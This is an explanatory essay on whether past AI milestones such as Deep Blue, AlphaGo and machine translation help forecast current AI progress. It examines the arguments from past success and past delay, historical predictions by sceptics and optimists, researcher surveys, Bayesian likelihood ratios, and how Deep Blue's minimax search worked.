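# Do past automation milestones predict what AI can do now? Solved problems, long waits and forecasting

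## The two arguments drawn from earlier automation

Since the 1950s, computers have taken over a series of tasks that many people once thought no machine could do. One computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Phones now turn speech into text, and free websites translate between languages. People who argue about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do today, or will do soon, often cite this history to support opposite conclusions.

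In debates about AI, one side usually argues that people once said computers would never play chess or translate a newspaper, that computers now do both, and that they will eventually get right whatever they still get wrong. The other side replies that a solved problem proves nothing about an unsolved one, and that the earlier successes took half a century. Both sides have the history roughly right but disagree about what follows from it, and often they are answering different questions.

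### Some terms

An *automation milestone* is a dated event at which a machine first does a stated task to a stated standard. One task can have several milestones, each with a different standard. Chess programs passed one when they could complete a legal game, and another decades later, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

A *barrier* is a task or ability that machines have not mastered at a given time and that many people think is hard to automate. Go was a barrier in 2010 but is no longer one. The *waiting time* runs from a stated start (when someone poses the problem, first attempts it, or gets a program to beginner level) to a stated finish (such as expert level or dependable use). Changing either point can add or remove decades, so "chess took fifty years" means little without a stated start and finish.

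A forecaster who reasons from history also needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases treated as similar to the present one, and a *base rate*, which is how often, or how fast, something happened within that class. In *This Time Isn't Different*, the economist Robin Hanson places the present excitement about AI in the class of automation booms, which he says have occurred every few decades for centuries, each with loud predictions that machines would soon put everyone out of work. The base rate of those predictions coming true is zero so far. Someone else could place the same AI systems in the class of attempts to build machines that win at board games, where nearly every serious attempt by researchers has eventually led to a machine that wins. The history alone doesn't show which class is right.

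The kind of machine that reached a milestone also matters. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, was programmed by hand. Its builders wrote most of its criteria for judging chess positions themselves, and the hardware searched through enormous numbers of possible moves. The "expert systems" of the 1980s were also hand-programmed, with rules supplied by human specialists, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how often they failed in situations that the rules did not cover. From the 1990s researchers increasingly built programs that learn from data, but mostly for one task at a time. AlexNet (2012) sorted photographs into categories and AlphaGo (2016) played Go. Even AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi with a single learning algorithm, needed separate training for each game. Developers of today's general-purpose language models instead train one network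 on a vast body of text, and that same network then translates, answers questions and writes computer code. With a language model, progress on one task can come with progress on another, and people can measure how often it does.

### The argument from past success

In *The future history of AI*, Ken Perlin makes the first argument, that there is a long list of things everybody knew AI would never do, "until it did". His list includes chess, Go, handwriting recognition, ping-pong and speech-to-text, which he used to dictate the post to his phone. He grants that self-driving cars may have had a setback, but says they "are sure to follow".

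That last step needs more support than the list provides. Spelled out, the argument from past success has four premises:

1. Machines once could not do certain tasks, and many people said that they never would.
2. Machines now do those tasks.
3. The tasks that machines cannot do today resemble the earlier ones in whatever respects allowed the earlier ones to fall.
4. The things that brought the earlier barriers down (researchers, money, computing power) are still at work.

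Conclusion: the present barriers will fall too.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2 for chess or Go, but premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because "everybody knew" often turns out to mean that a few people said so in quotable terms. Most published versions of the argument rely on premise 4. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites AlexNet, Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the language model GPT-3 as evidence that the field is good at overcoming obstacles. It adds that this should continue because private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams. It concludes, more cautiously than Perlin, that researchers will "probably" surmount any remaining obstacles, but that nobody knows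 how long that would take.

Critics dispute premise 3. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, objects to sorting problems into those already solved and those not yet solved, because this suggests that only time separates them. A problem that seemed to require general intelligence may turn out to be solvable with a narrow trick. In that case, she argues, the solution implies nothing about progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", and Mitchell repeats his brother Stuart's comparison that it was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. On this view, adding researchers does not help much, at least if they all work on narrow methods.

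The list of past milestones also includes only tasks that have been automated, so a base rate calculated from it will be 100 percent, however many other tasks machines still can't do. A fair count would start with the tasks people considered barriers in, say, 1970, and then check how many have since been automated.

### The argument from past delay

The second argument draws on the same milestones but concerns timing. In 1961 researchers already had programs that played checkers and chess, proved geometry theorems and recognised letters, and some expected a great deal more very soon. Machines that transcribe voicemail and translate documents did become a familiar part of daily life, but only fifty years later, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts to see whether they should change present ones,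 reports encountering the view that AI has been over-hyped so often that today's projections are probably too optimistic too.

As premises:

1. Earlier barriers took decades to fall, counting from the first serious attempts.
2. Today's barriers resemble the earlier ones in whatever respects made the earlier ones slow.
3. Most of the waiting time for today's barriers still lies ahead.

Conclusion: the present barriers will probably take decades too.

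People seldom state premise 3, and the argument fails without it. Suppose that giving machines common sense takes seventy years from the first attempts. Researchers were already struggling with common sense in the 1960s, so a seventy-year wait would be nearly over. A long total wait implies a long remaining wait only if work on the problem began recently, so anyone arguing from delay has to say when it began.

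Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) shows how much a forecast of the next AI breakthrough depends on which past advance it starts from. He addresses people who think that language models will never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person) and that the world must therefore wait for a new breakthrough. He accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how long the breakthrough would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given number of years should be expected to last about as many again. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, so the rule puts the next advance of that size about nine years away, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates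 to 2010, the expected wait is about sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within five.

Alexander also reasons from past waits, but he gets a much less comfortable answer than "decades" because he counts from the latest breakthrough, while the person who says chess took half a century counts from the first attempt. His figures depend heavily on the rule of thumb, which he thinks overstates the wait because there are now so many more researchers. They also concern the arrival of an idea, not of a finished machine.

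Some sceptics do not argue from delay. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists abilities that its author thinks machines still lack, such as hierarchical planning, or breaking a task like making a sandwich into smaller tasks nested inside one another. But the author says it is hard to predict how long each problem will take to solve, because progress in basic science is unpredictable. This position is harder to refute with a list of dates than the claim that solving the problems will take decades.

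The reply in the opening exchange was that a solved problem proves nothing about an unsolved one, and that the solved one took half a century anyway. But if past problems are so unlike present ones that we can learn nothing from their solution, we can learn nothing from the fifty years either. A consistent sceptic has to drop one half of the reply or explain why the past is a good guide to speed but a poor guide to success. One possible explanation is that today's barriers are harder than chess in every way, so the wait for chess is a minimum. The optimist has a matching problem, and cannot use the resemblance to argue that a barrier will fall and then ignore it when asked how soon.

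### Ever, now and when

The conclusions of the two arguments are compatible, since today's barriers might all be overcome but it could take forty years. People still disagree because they confuse three questions: whether a machine can *ever* do the task, whether present systems can do it *now*, and *when* a machine will do it.

In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. A reader of the report who said that computers could not yet translate a newspaper article was right, but would have been wrong to add that they never would, which the committee had not claimed. An enthusiast who promised that year that good machine translation would arrive by 1976 was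 right that it would come but badly wrong about when.

People can make the same mistakes today. Someone who pastes a foreign news story into a chatbot and gets back a readable English version has learned something about what AI can do now, for that kind of text and that pair of languages. If they conclude that it will be interpreting in court next year, they are predicting when AI will be able to do a different task. Even for news stories, whether AI can do the job depends on the standard. A machine translation could be good enough for a reader who only wants to follow the story well before an editor would print one unchecked.

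Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a system gains a capability, when it is deployed in the economy, and when the changes in society that may follow take place. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its human authors directed and checked it.) The distinction shows up in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions, which can by itself shift answers by ten or fifteen years, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues also find experts divided over whether current approaches can reach AGI at all.

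### From "no guarantee" to how much evidence

"Past success does not guarantee future success" is true, but so is the same caution about any inference from experience. An insurer has no guarantee that next year's house fires will resemble last year's, and sets a premium anyway. Past delay does not guarantee future delay either, so the remark supports neither side. The two people need to settle how much a past milestone should change anyone's expectations.

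Probability theory has a standard way to put this. Let H be some claim about the future, for instance that machines will do a certain unsolved task within ten years. Then

odds of H after the milestone = odds of H before × (probability of the milestone if H is true ÷ probability of the milestone if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the milestone was just as likely whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind. Suppose someone starts out giving H a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 10 would raise that chance to about 71 percent, but a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to only about 23 percent. Most of the dispute over past success is about whether the ratio is nearer to 10 or to 1.

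Chess shows how much opinion can change about whether a milestone is evidence that general intelligence is close. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many AI researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. They would have seen a champion chess machine as enormous evidence that general intelligence was close, because they could hardly imagine such a machine without it. *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that this seemed reasonable because the only known chess players were people, who have general intelligence. Programmers then built decent chess programs by methods that had very little to do with general intelligence, so the evidence turned out to be weaker than it had seemed, but a sensible person might well have misjudged its strength beforehand.

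Failure to automate a task can be more informative than success. If computers still couldn't play decent chess in 2026, that would be strong evidence against machines soon matching people at every kind of thinking, because a machine that did so would also have to play chess. The fact that computers can play chess is weaker evidence in favour, since they could do so whether general intelligence was near or far off.

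The usefulness of old milestones also depends on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies to be of limited value for AGI, because nothing like it has happened before. That is a fair worry about AGI, but it applies less to a forecast about, say, machine interpreting in court, where forecasters can draw comparisons with decades of work on speech recognition and translation.

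## What the record of failed predictions shows

The argument from past success starts from the claim that sceptics wrongly said machines would never do certain things. Some sceptics did say this. The mathematician George Pólya wrote in 1954 that people could build a machine to draw logical conclusions but never one to draw probabilistic inferences. Spam filters now draw such inferences when they estimate from the words in a message how likely it is to be junk. In 1989, after winning a two-game match against one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Garry Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he called impossible. Deep Blue beat him eight years later, but it could not do any of those other things.

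So the premise has some support. But the writings of Mortimer Taube and Hubert Dreyfus, two sceptics people often quote on chess, don't fit it neatly.

### What Taube and Dreyfus said

Around 1960 Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". In his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*, he accused AI researchers of passing off hopes as results, as Bardi (2024) recounts in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*. His remark about chess was a claim about what counts as playing, though quoted alone it looks like a forecast that Deep Blue refuted. A human player sees that the squares between two pieces are empty, while a computer has to calculate it, and Taube thought that much of the enjoyment of chess came from seeing such things. In his sense of "game", machines couldn't play one however good their moves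 were. This isn't a great argument, since blind people can learn and play chess, but no chess result could prove it wrong.

Taube's argument about translation has fared worse. He argued that translation takes intuition, because the elements of different languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, found little support for the claim about computers beyond a misapplied theorem of mathematical logic. Free websites now translate well enough for everyday reading, so either translation doesn't need intuition or computers have something that does the same job.

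Dreyfus is a harder case because he was describing the chess programs of the time. According to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), he mentioned in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) a program that lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and said that in 1965 there was still no program that could beat an amateur. In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Thirty years later a news story claimed that he had declared in the 1960s that no computer would *ever* beat a ten-year-old, and then had to take it back.

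Journalists had already blurred his position before he lost. They reported that computers can't and won't win the world chess championship, which could mean "ever" or "within the next ten years". The prediction was wrong if it meant "ever", but correct with about twenty years to spare if it meant the next ten years. His poor relations with AI researchers made the confusion worse. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus".

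Dreyfus also made a claim about future machines in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that only two could be programmed. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Taken literally, this was wrong, since the systems that now translate and hold conversations run on digital computers.

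Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably. He expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's 1965 report, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", he meant one programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the day. On this reading, today's language systems don't prove Dreyfus wrong, because they learn from text instead of following such rules. But he was still wrong about chess, at least if he meant to include it among the activities out of reach, because Deep Blue's builders wrote its criteria by hand.

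### Sceptics who were right about the machines of their day

The claim that no chess program could beat an amateur was true in 1965 but false by 1967. In August 1968 The Spectator's *The brain game* reported that Greenblatt's program had won 27 games, drawn eight and lost 25 at Edinburgh, and had beaten a class C player in a Boston tournament the year before. A claim about existing machines needs a date, because people who repeat it without one turn it into a forecast, often one the author never made.

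Other sceptics of the period made similarly limited claims and were mostly right. Burck (1964) explained in the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that people often can't say how they classify what they see, yet a researcher who wants a machine to do the same has to specify how. This was an obstacle for anyone programming by hand, but it mattered much less once programs could learn to classify from examples, which a few experimental machines were already attempting.

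Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that a computer can imitate any other machine, but only if someone can describe that machine exactly, and that nobody can describe the brain that way. In 1963 he judged machine translation poor but perhaps good enough to give a reader the general idea. He thought first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning and might take a while. He called simulated networks of nerve cells important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The AlexNet network came 49 years after he wrote that.

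At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs. McCarthy told him that his view of computers was static and already partly out of date. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a room-sized machine of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait?" The two sides weren't quite disagreeing, since McCarthy and Minsky were talking about what machines could eventually do and Pierce was asking when.

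Claims about existing machines go out of date at least as quickly now. Sarma and colleagues report that leading *benchmarks* (fixed sets of test tasks with a score) often reach *saturation* within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them. Someone who correctly says that current systems fail a certain test may still have to withdraw the statement two years later, as Dreyfus would have had to.

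### Scepticism as a generalisation from familiar machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as being kind, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were relying on induction from the thousands of machines they had seen. Each of those machines was built for one narrow purpose and was useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing replied that many of these limits came from the machines' tiny storage capacity, and that a reliable induction would need a much wider sample.

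If Turing was right, the sceptic who says "never" and the enthusiast who says "it will fall like the others" are both extrapolating from past cases, but from different samples. Dreyfus's book, for example, began with fifteen years of AI projects. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he found the same sequence repeatedly: a minor early success, grandiose promises, diminishing returns, then silence. This was good evidence about the next project to use the same methods, but much weaker evidence about machines built on different principles, because his sample contained hardly any.

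The warning applies to optimists too. Someone who has watched language models beat one benchmark after another over the past few years has seen many tests but only a few kinds of system, nearly all trained in similar ways. They can reasonably expect models to beat the next benchmark of the same sort, but they have only a small sample for predicting performance on tasks that don't look like benchmarks.

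### The optimists' record

Enthusiasts made dated forecasts more often than sceptics did, so their errors are easier to measure. The best known is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. When the ten years were up, the best chess programs were just starting to beat amateurs. Muehlhauser looked up the original sources of many such forecasts, including these:

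| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue won in 1997, after forty years |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962 | Machines will begin designing ever better machines around 1978 | They did not |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Far from solved in the 1990s |
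| I. J. Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years | None by 2004 |
| 67 computer scientists, surveyed in 1972 | 27 percent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years | None by 1992 |

Good's expected wait grew between his forecasts. In 1962 he predicted an event sixteen years away, and in 1970 he put a closely related event twenty-four years away. Simon correctly predicted what would happen in chess, but it took four times as long as he expected. A sceptic who reasons from "not soon" to "never" makes roughly the opposite mistake, being right about the wait but wrong about the outcome.

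Muehlhauser concluded that the field was not always over-hyped, at least not in the way people usually describe. He places the peak of the hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. A collection of published predictions contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Investors and companies were very excited in the early 1980s, but mainly about business uses of expert systems. One such system, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues against overselling.

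Some of the famous quotations are also weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". He was badly wrong about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980, but he didn't expect them to leave people without work. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face service work.

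A second quotation may have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher interviewed for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later claimed that his view at the time had been closer to McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of that joke dates from 1977.

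Experts disagreed at the time, too. In the 1972 survey, 42 percent of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years, the most popular of the three answers. That answer looks sensible now, but more than half of the respondents expected such machines by 2022.

Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have believed people like Simon and Minsky if he had read for fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly with them. After more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, because he can't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collected predictions, because 46 of the 65 come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people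 one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Famous quotations are a poorer sample of opinion than surveys because each was selected as worth repeating, while a survey puts the same question to many people before anyone knows the answer. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed two surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The first ran in May and June 2016 and had 352 respondents. The second ran mostly in the autumn of 2019 and produced usable forecasts from 296 of the 2,652 researchers contacted. In 2019 each person gave forecasts for three milestones from a list that ranged from winning a competition at the video game Angry Birds to writing a New York Times bestseller. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, giving the probability of success by each year, and combined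 the curves.

The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones to be met by 1 January 2022, with a 95 percent interval of one to seven, and two were. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65 by the same date, with an interval of zero to four, and one was. Progress was slower than forecast in both cases, but the gaps were small enough to be chance. The wording of the questions accounts for some of the shortfall in the first survey. It asked when a milestone would be *feasible* for a top laboratory within a year if it chose to try, but a milestone counted as resolved only when someone had publicly done it. Some milestones may have been feasible by 2022 without anyone attempting them.

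The two milestones that were reached came earlier than forecast. In July 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents had given even odds of this happening. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari video games. The 2016 respondents had given even odds of this by late 2033, more than thirteen years later. The 2019 group, answering five or six months before Agent57 was announced, gave even odds by 2024.

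The 2016 respondents look too pessimistic if we count only the barriers that fell, but across the whole list they were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, they gave even odds that a machine would beat the best human players at Angry Birds by the middle of 2020. None had by the start of 2022, but missed milestones like this one get little attention.

Forecasts for more distant events have changed a lot. Between 2016 and 2019, the researchers' date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and 13 of the 18 milestones on both lists moved earlier, but their date for human-level machines hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Even allowing for technical progress that year, a shift that large suggests that the earlier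 answers had no firm basis. Nobody can yet check the later ones either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test calibration, meaning whether events that people call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of AI experts and of people with strong forecasting records. In 2026 it reported that the actual score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems, was 33 percent, compared with a forecast of 14 percent. The institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

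A bad forecast for a programming test is weak evidence that the same experts' dates for AGI are also too late, though they may be. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between people's forecasts for individual milestones and their forecasts for human-level machines, so the respondents don't seem to have derived one from the other.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from its users, have moved in both directions. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates tied to its criteria for AGI had shrunk from fifty years away to five by 2025. But between 2025 and 2026, roughly when experts were underestimating AI results on a programming benchmark, the date for a broader milestone that Metaculus calls "weakly general AI" moved later. In July 2026, the site's question list showed August 2028.

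### Which barriers people remember

Enthusiasts tend to cite the sceptics who said "never", while sceptics cite Simon's ten-year forecast. Hardly anyone quotes Pierce, who was right but said nothing memorable about the future. Lists of famous milestones are selective in the same way, and the likelihood ratio from the previous section can quantify the effect of this selection.

Under hypothesis A, every barrier, easy or hard, has a 0.95 probability of falling within fifty years of the first serious attempts. Under hypothesis B, the probability is the same for easy barriers but only 0.3 for hard ones. Someone starts out thinking A and B equally likely and then learns that five barriers fell within that period.

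Suppose first that the five are a random draw from a pool that is half easy and half hard. Under B, the chance that any one of them falls is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625

Under A it is 0.95, so each fallen barrier multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.95 ÷ 0.625 = 1.52. If the barriers are independent, five of them multiply the odds by 1.52⁵, or about 8.1, which is enough to raise the probability of A from 50 percent to about 89 percent.

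Now suppose researchers had only ever tried easy problems. An easy barrier has a 0.95 chance of falling under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of A stays at 50 percent, however many barriers fall. If four fifths of the pool is easy, the ratio for each fallen barrier is about 1.16, and five fallen barriers raise the probability of A to about 68 percent.

These figures assume that we would have heard about any failures. Suppose there is also a sixth barrier, drawn from the half-easy, half-hard pool, that has not fallen in fifty years. A gave that outcome a probability of 0.05 and B gave it 0.375, so it multiplies the odds of A by about 0.13. That nearly cancels the effect of the other five, and the probability of A drops from 89 percent to 52. Someone who remembers the five successes but forgets the failure will be much too confident in A.

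One way to find out which of these cases is closest to the real record is to use lists that people wrote before the outcomes were known. In June 1966 a New Yorker article, excerpted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, mocked the idea that computers were about to take over office work. It said they would first have to master what children and some animals can do: playing games, recognising patterns, solving easy problems and reading sentences. Computers now do all four. The writer chose tasks that he thought machines were failing at, so he did not pick them because computers would later master them.

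In 1960 Simon listed kinds of work where he expected people to keep an economic advantage over machines, though he didn't claim that machines could never do them. More than sixty years later, people still do most work on rough ground and most face-to-face service, largely as he expected. In 1961 Shannon named pattern recognition, judgement and insight as unusually difficult for computers. Computers can now do most pattern recognition, but "judgement" and "insight" are too vague for anyone to say whether computers have achieved them.

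The record includes hard problems as well as easy ones. Reading sentences, for example, was hard by the standards of 1966. But researchers don't choose problems at random. They pick ones they hope to solve, funders prefer ones with visible progress, and many of the famous milestones are games with fixed rules and a clear winner. So the pool seems to have somewhat more easy barriers than hard ones, which in the example would put the probability of A between 50 and 89 percent before counting the failures. The missed dates for driverless cars don't count as a failure in the example yet, because serious work on them began in the 1980s and the fifty years aren't up.

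The weakness in this argument is the difficulty of deciding which barriers count as hard. If a barrier known to be hard falls, it multiplies the odds for A by 0.95 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.2, which is more than two random draws together. But people judged chess to be hard, and machines mastered it with a method that hardly anyone would call thinking, so a problem that is hard for people may be easy for machines. A sceptic who relabels each problem as easy once a machine has solved it makes hypothesis B impossible to refute, because no barrier that falls will count as hard. The only way to prevent this is to say which problems are hard before they're solved and not change the labels afterwards.

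## Why one solved problem may not help with the next

Chess is hard for people, but a machine mastered it while doing very little of what people do when they play. Dreyfus used the term *first-step fallacy* for the mistake of counting such a success as progress towards general intelligence. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. The two men used it for different mistakes, and only Dreyfus's version fits the later history of chess well.

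### Bar-Hillel's fallacy and Dreyfus's

Bar-Hillel was talking about progress on a single task. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that the distance from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it correctly. People who see a machine do something badly for the first time tend to assume that with patience and more engineering it will do it correctly. In an October 1967 talk, he gave the example of chess, saying that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, nobody can infer that it will play the rest of the game well.

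Bar-Hillel withdrew the example as soon as he gave it, telling the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. The day before, Seymour Papert had told the same symposium that Greenblatt's program, which had beaten Dreyfus, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel later went to MIT and played the program himself. It made standard opening moves, each within about a second. On the tenth move he got fed up and played something no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

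So the example was a good one in 1967, but patience and more engineering did produce a champion thirty years later. Bar-Hillel's fallacy is a useful warning about how long the rest of the work may take, but it can't show that nobody will finish it.

Dreyfus was talking about progress from one task to all the others. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he described the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Mitchell finds the same belief in announcements of results. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, "a first step into cognitive systems".

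The expectation that one solved problem will help with the next tacitly assumes that abilities lie on a single line with general intelligence at the far end. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) describe this as an assumed continuity between the intelligence of a chess computer and the intelligence a person shows in everyday life. If that were true, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, should also have had a child's abilities, since they would lie further back on the line, but it had none of them.

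Abilities don't lie on a single line, but a weaker version of the argument from past success is still possible. Abilities might share parts, so that work on one supplies some of what another needs. A system that learns one task might get better at another, or researchers might learn a method on one problem and use it on the next. How much the abilities share depends on how the machine does the task.

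### What people expected chess to show

Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, attributed the favoured place of chess in early AI research to its reputation in the West as "a pure contest of intellect". Simon and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, compared it to the fruit fly in genetics, a standard subject that lets many researchers build on each other's findings. These researchers wanted to learn how people think, and they expected a program that played well to help.

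In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were among those who placed chess at the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He imagined that such a program, if asked for a game, might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

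Both expectations wrongly assume that there is only one way to play great chess. *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) explains why there are at least two. No player, human or machine, has enough computing power to examine every possible continuation, so a player can examine a few lines of play in depth or spend a little effort on each of a very large number. In 1997, Deep Blue looked at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov looked at two, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001).

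### How Deep Blue chose a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu designed Deep Blue's chips. As Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, tells the story, early programmers tried to imitate human chess thinking, until a program called Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that raw speed might get them further. Deep Blue followed a basic design that Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949:

1. The machine lists the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. The result is a branching tree of possible futures.
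2. It stops after a certain number of moves, because the tree is far too big to follow to the end of the game.
3. It gives each position at the end of a branch a score, using a formula called an *evaluation function*. The score estimates how far ahead the machine is, usually in pawns or hundredths of a pawn.
4. It works backwards from those scores. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for the machine, and where the machine is to move, it takes the best. This rule is called *minimax*.

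Suppose the machine has two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent can choose between a position worth +3 to the machine and one worth −1. After B, the choice is between +1 and +0.5. The machine plays B because it guarantees at least +0.5, whereas a competent opponent would respond to A by choosing the position worth −1.

A shortcut called *alpha-beta pruning* lets the machine skip most positions. If it has already found that B is worth +0.5, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1. It doesn't need to evaluate the opponent's other replies, because A can't be worth more than −1 if the opponent plays well. When the machine looks at the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation. A chess position has very roughly 35 legal moves, so four moves ahead (two by each side) there are 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, possible positions. With ideal pruning,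 the number to examine is closer to 35², or about 1,200, and Hsu reports that the count grew about a thousandfold with every four moves.

A chess program also has to avoid ending its search partway through a series of captures. If the search ends just after a queen captures a pawn, the position looks a pawn better, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Chess programs therefore keep following captures until the position settles. In one early test, this helped as much as searching four moves deeper, and it usually multiplied the number of positions searched by only two to four.

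Deep Blue ran all this on 480 special chips. It examined 200 million positions a second for about three minutes a move, or nearly 40 billion positions per move. It normally looked about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and followed some forcing sequences to about 40 moves.

Speed alone wasn't enough in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue was tied with Kasparov after four games but lost the last two after he had worked out its weaknesses. For the 1997 rematch, Hsu's team put more chess knowledge on the chips. Each feature of a position that the evaluation function counted had its own weight, which the team adjusted in software between games. Hsu remarks that he didn't need to play chess well himself, only to know whether a feature mattered.

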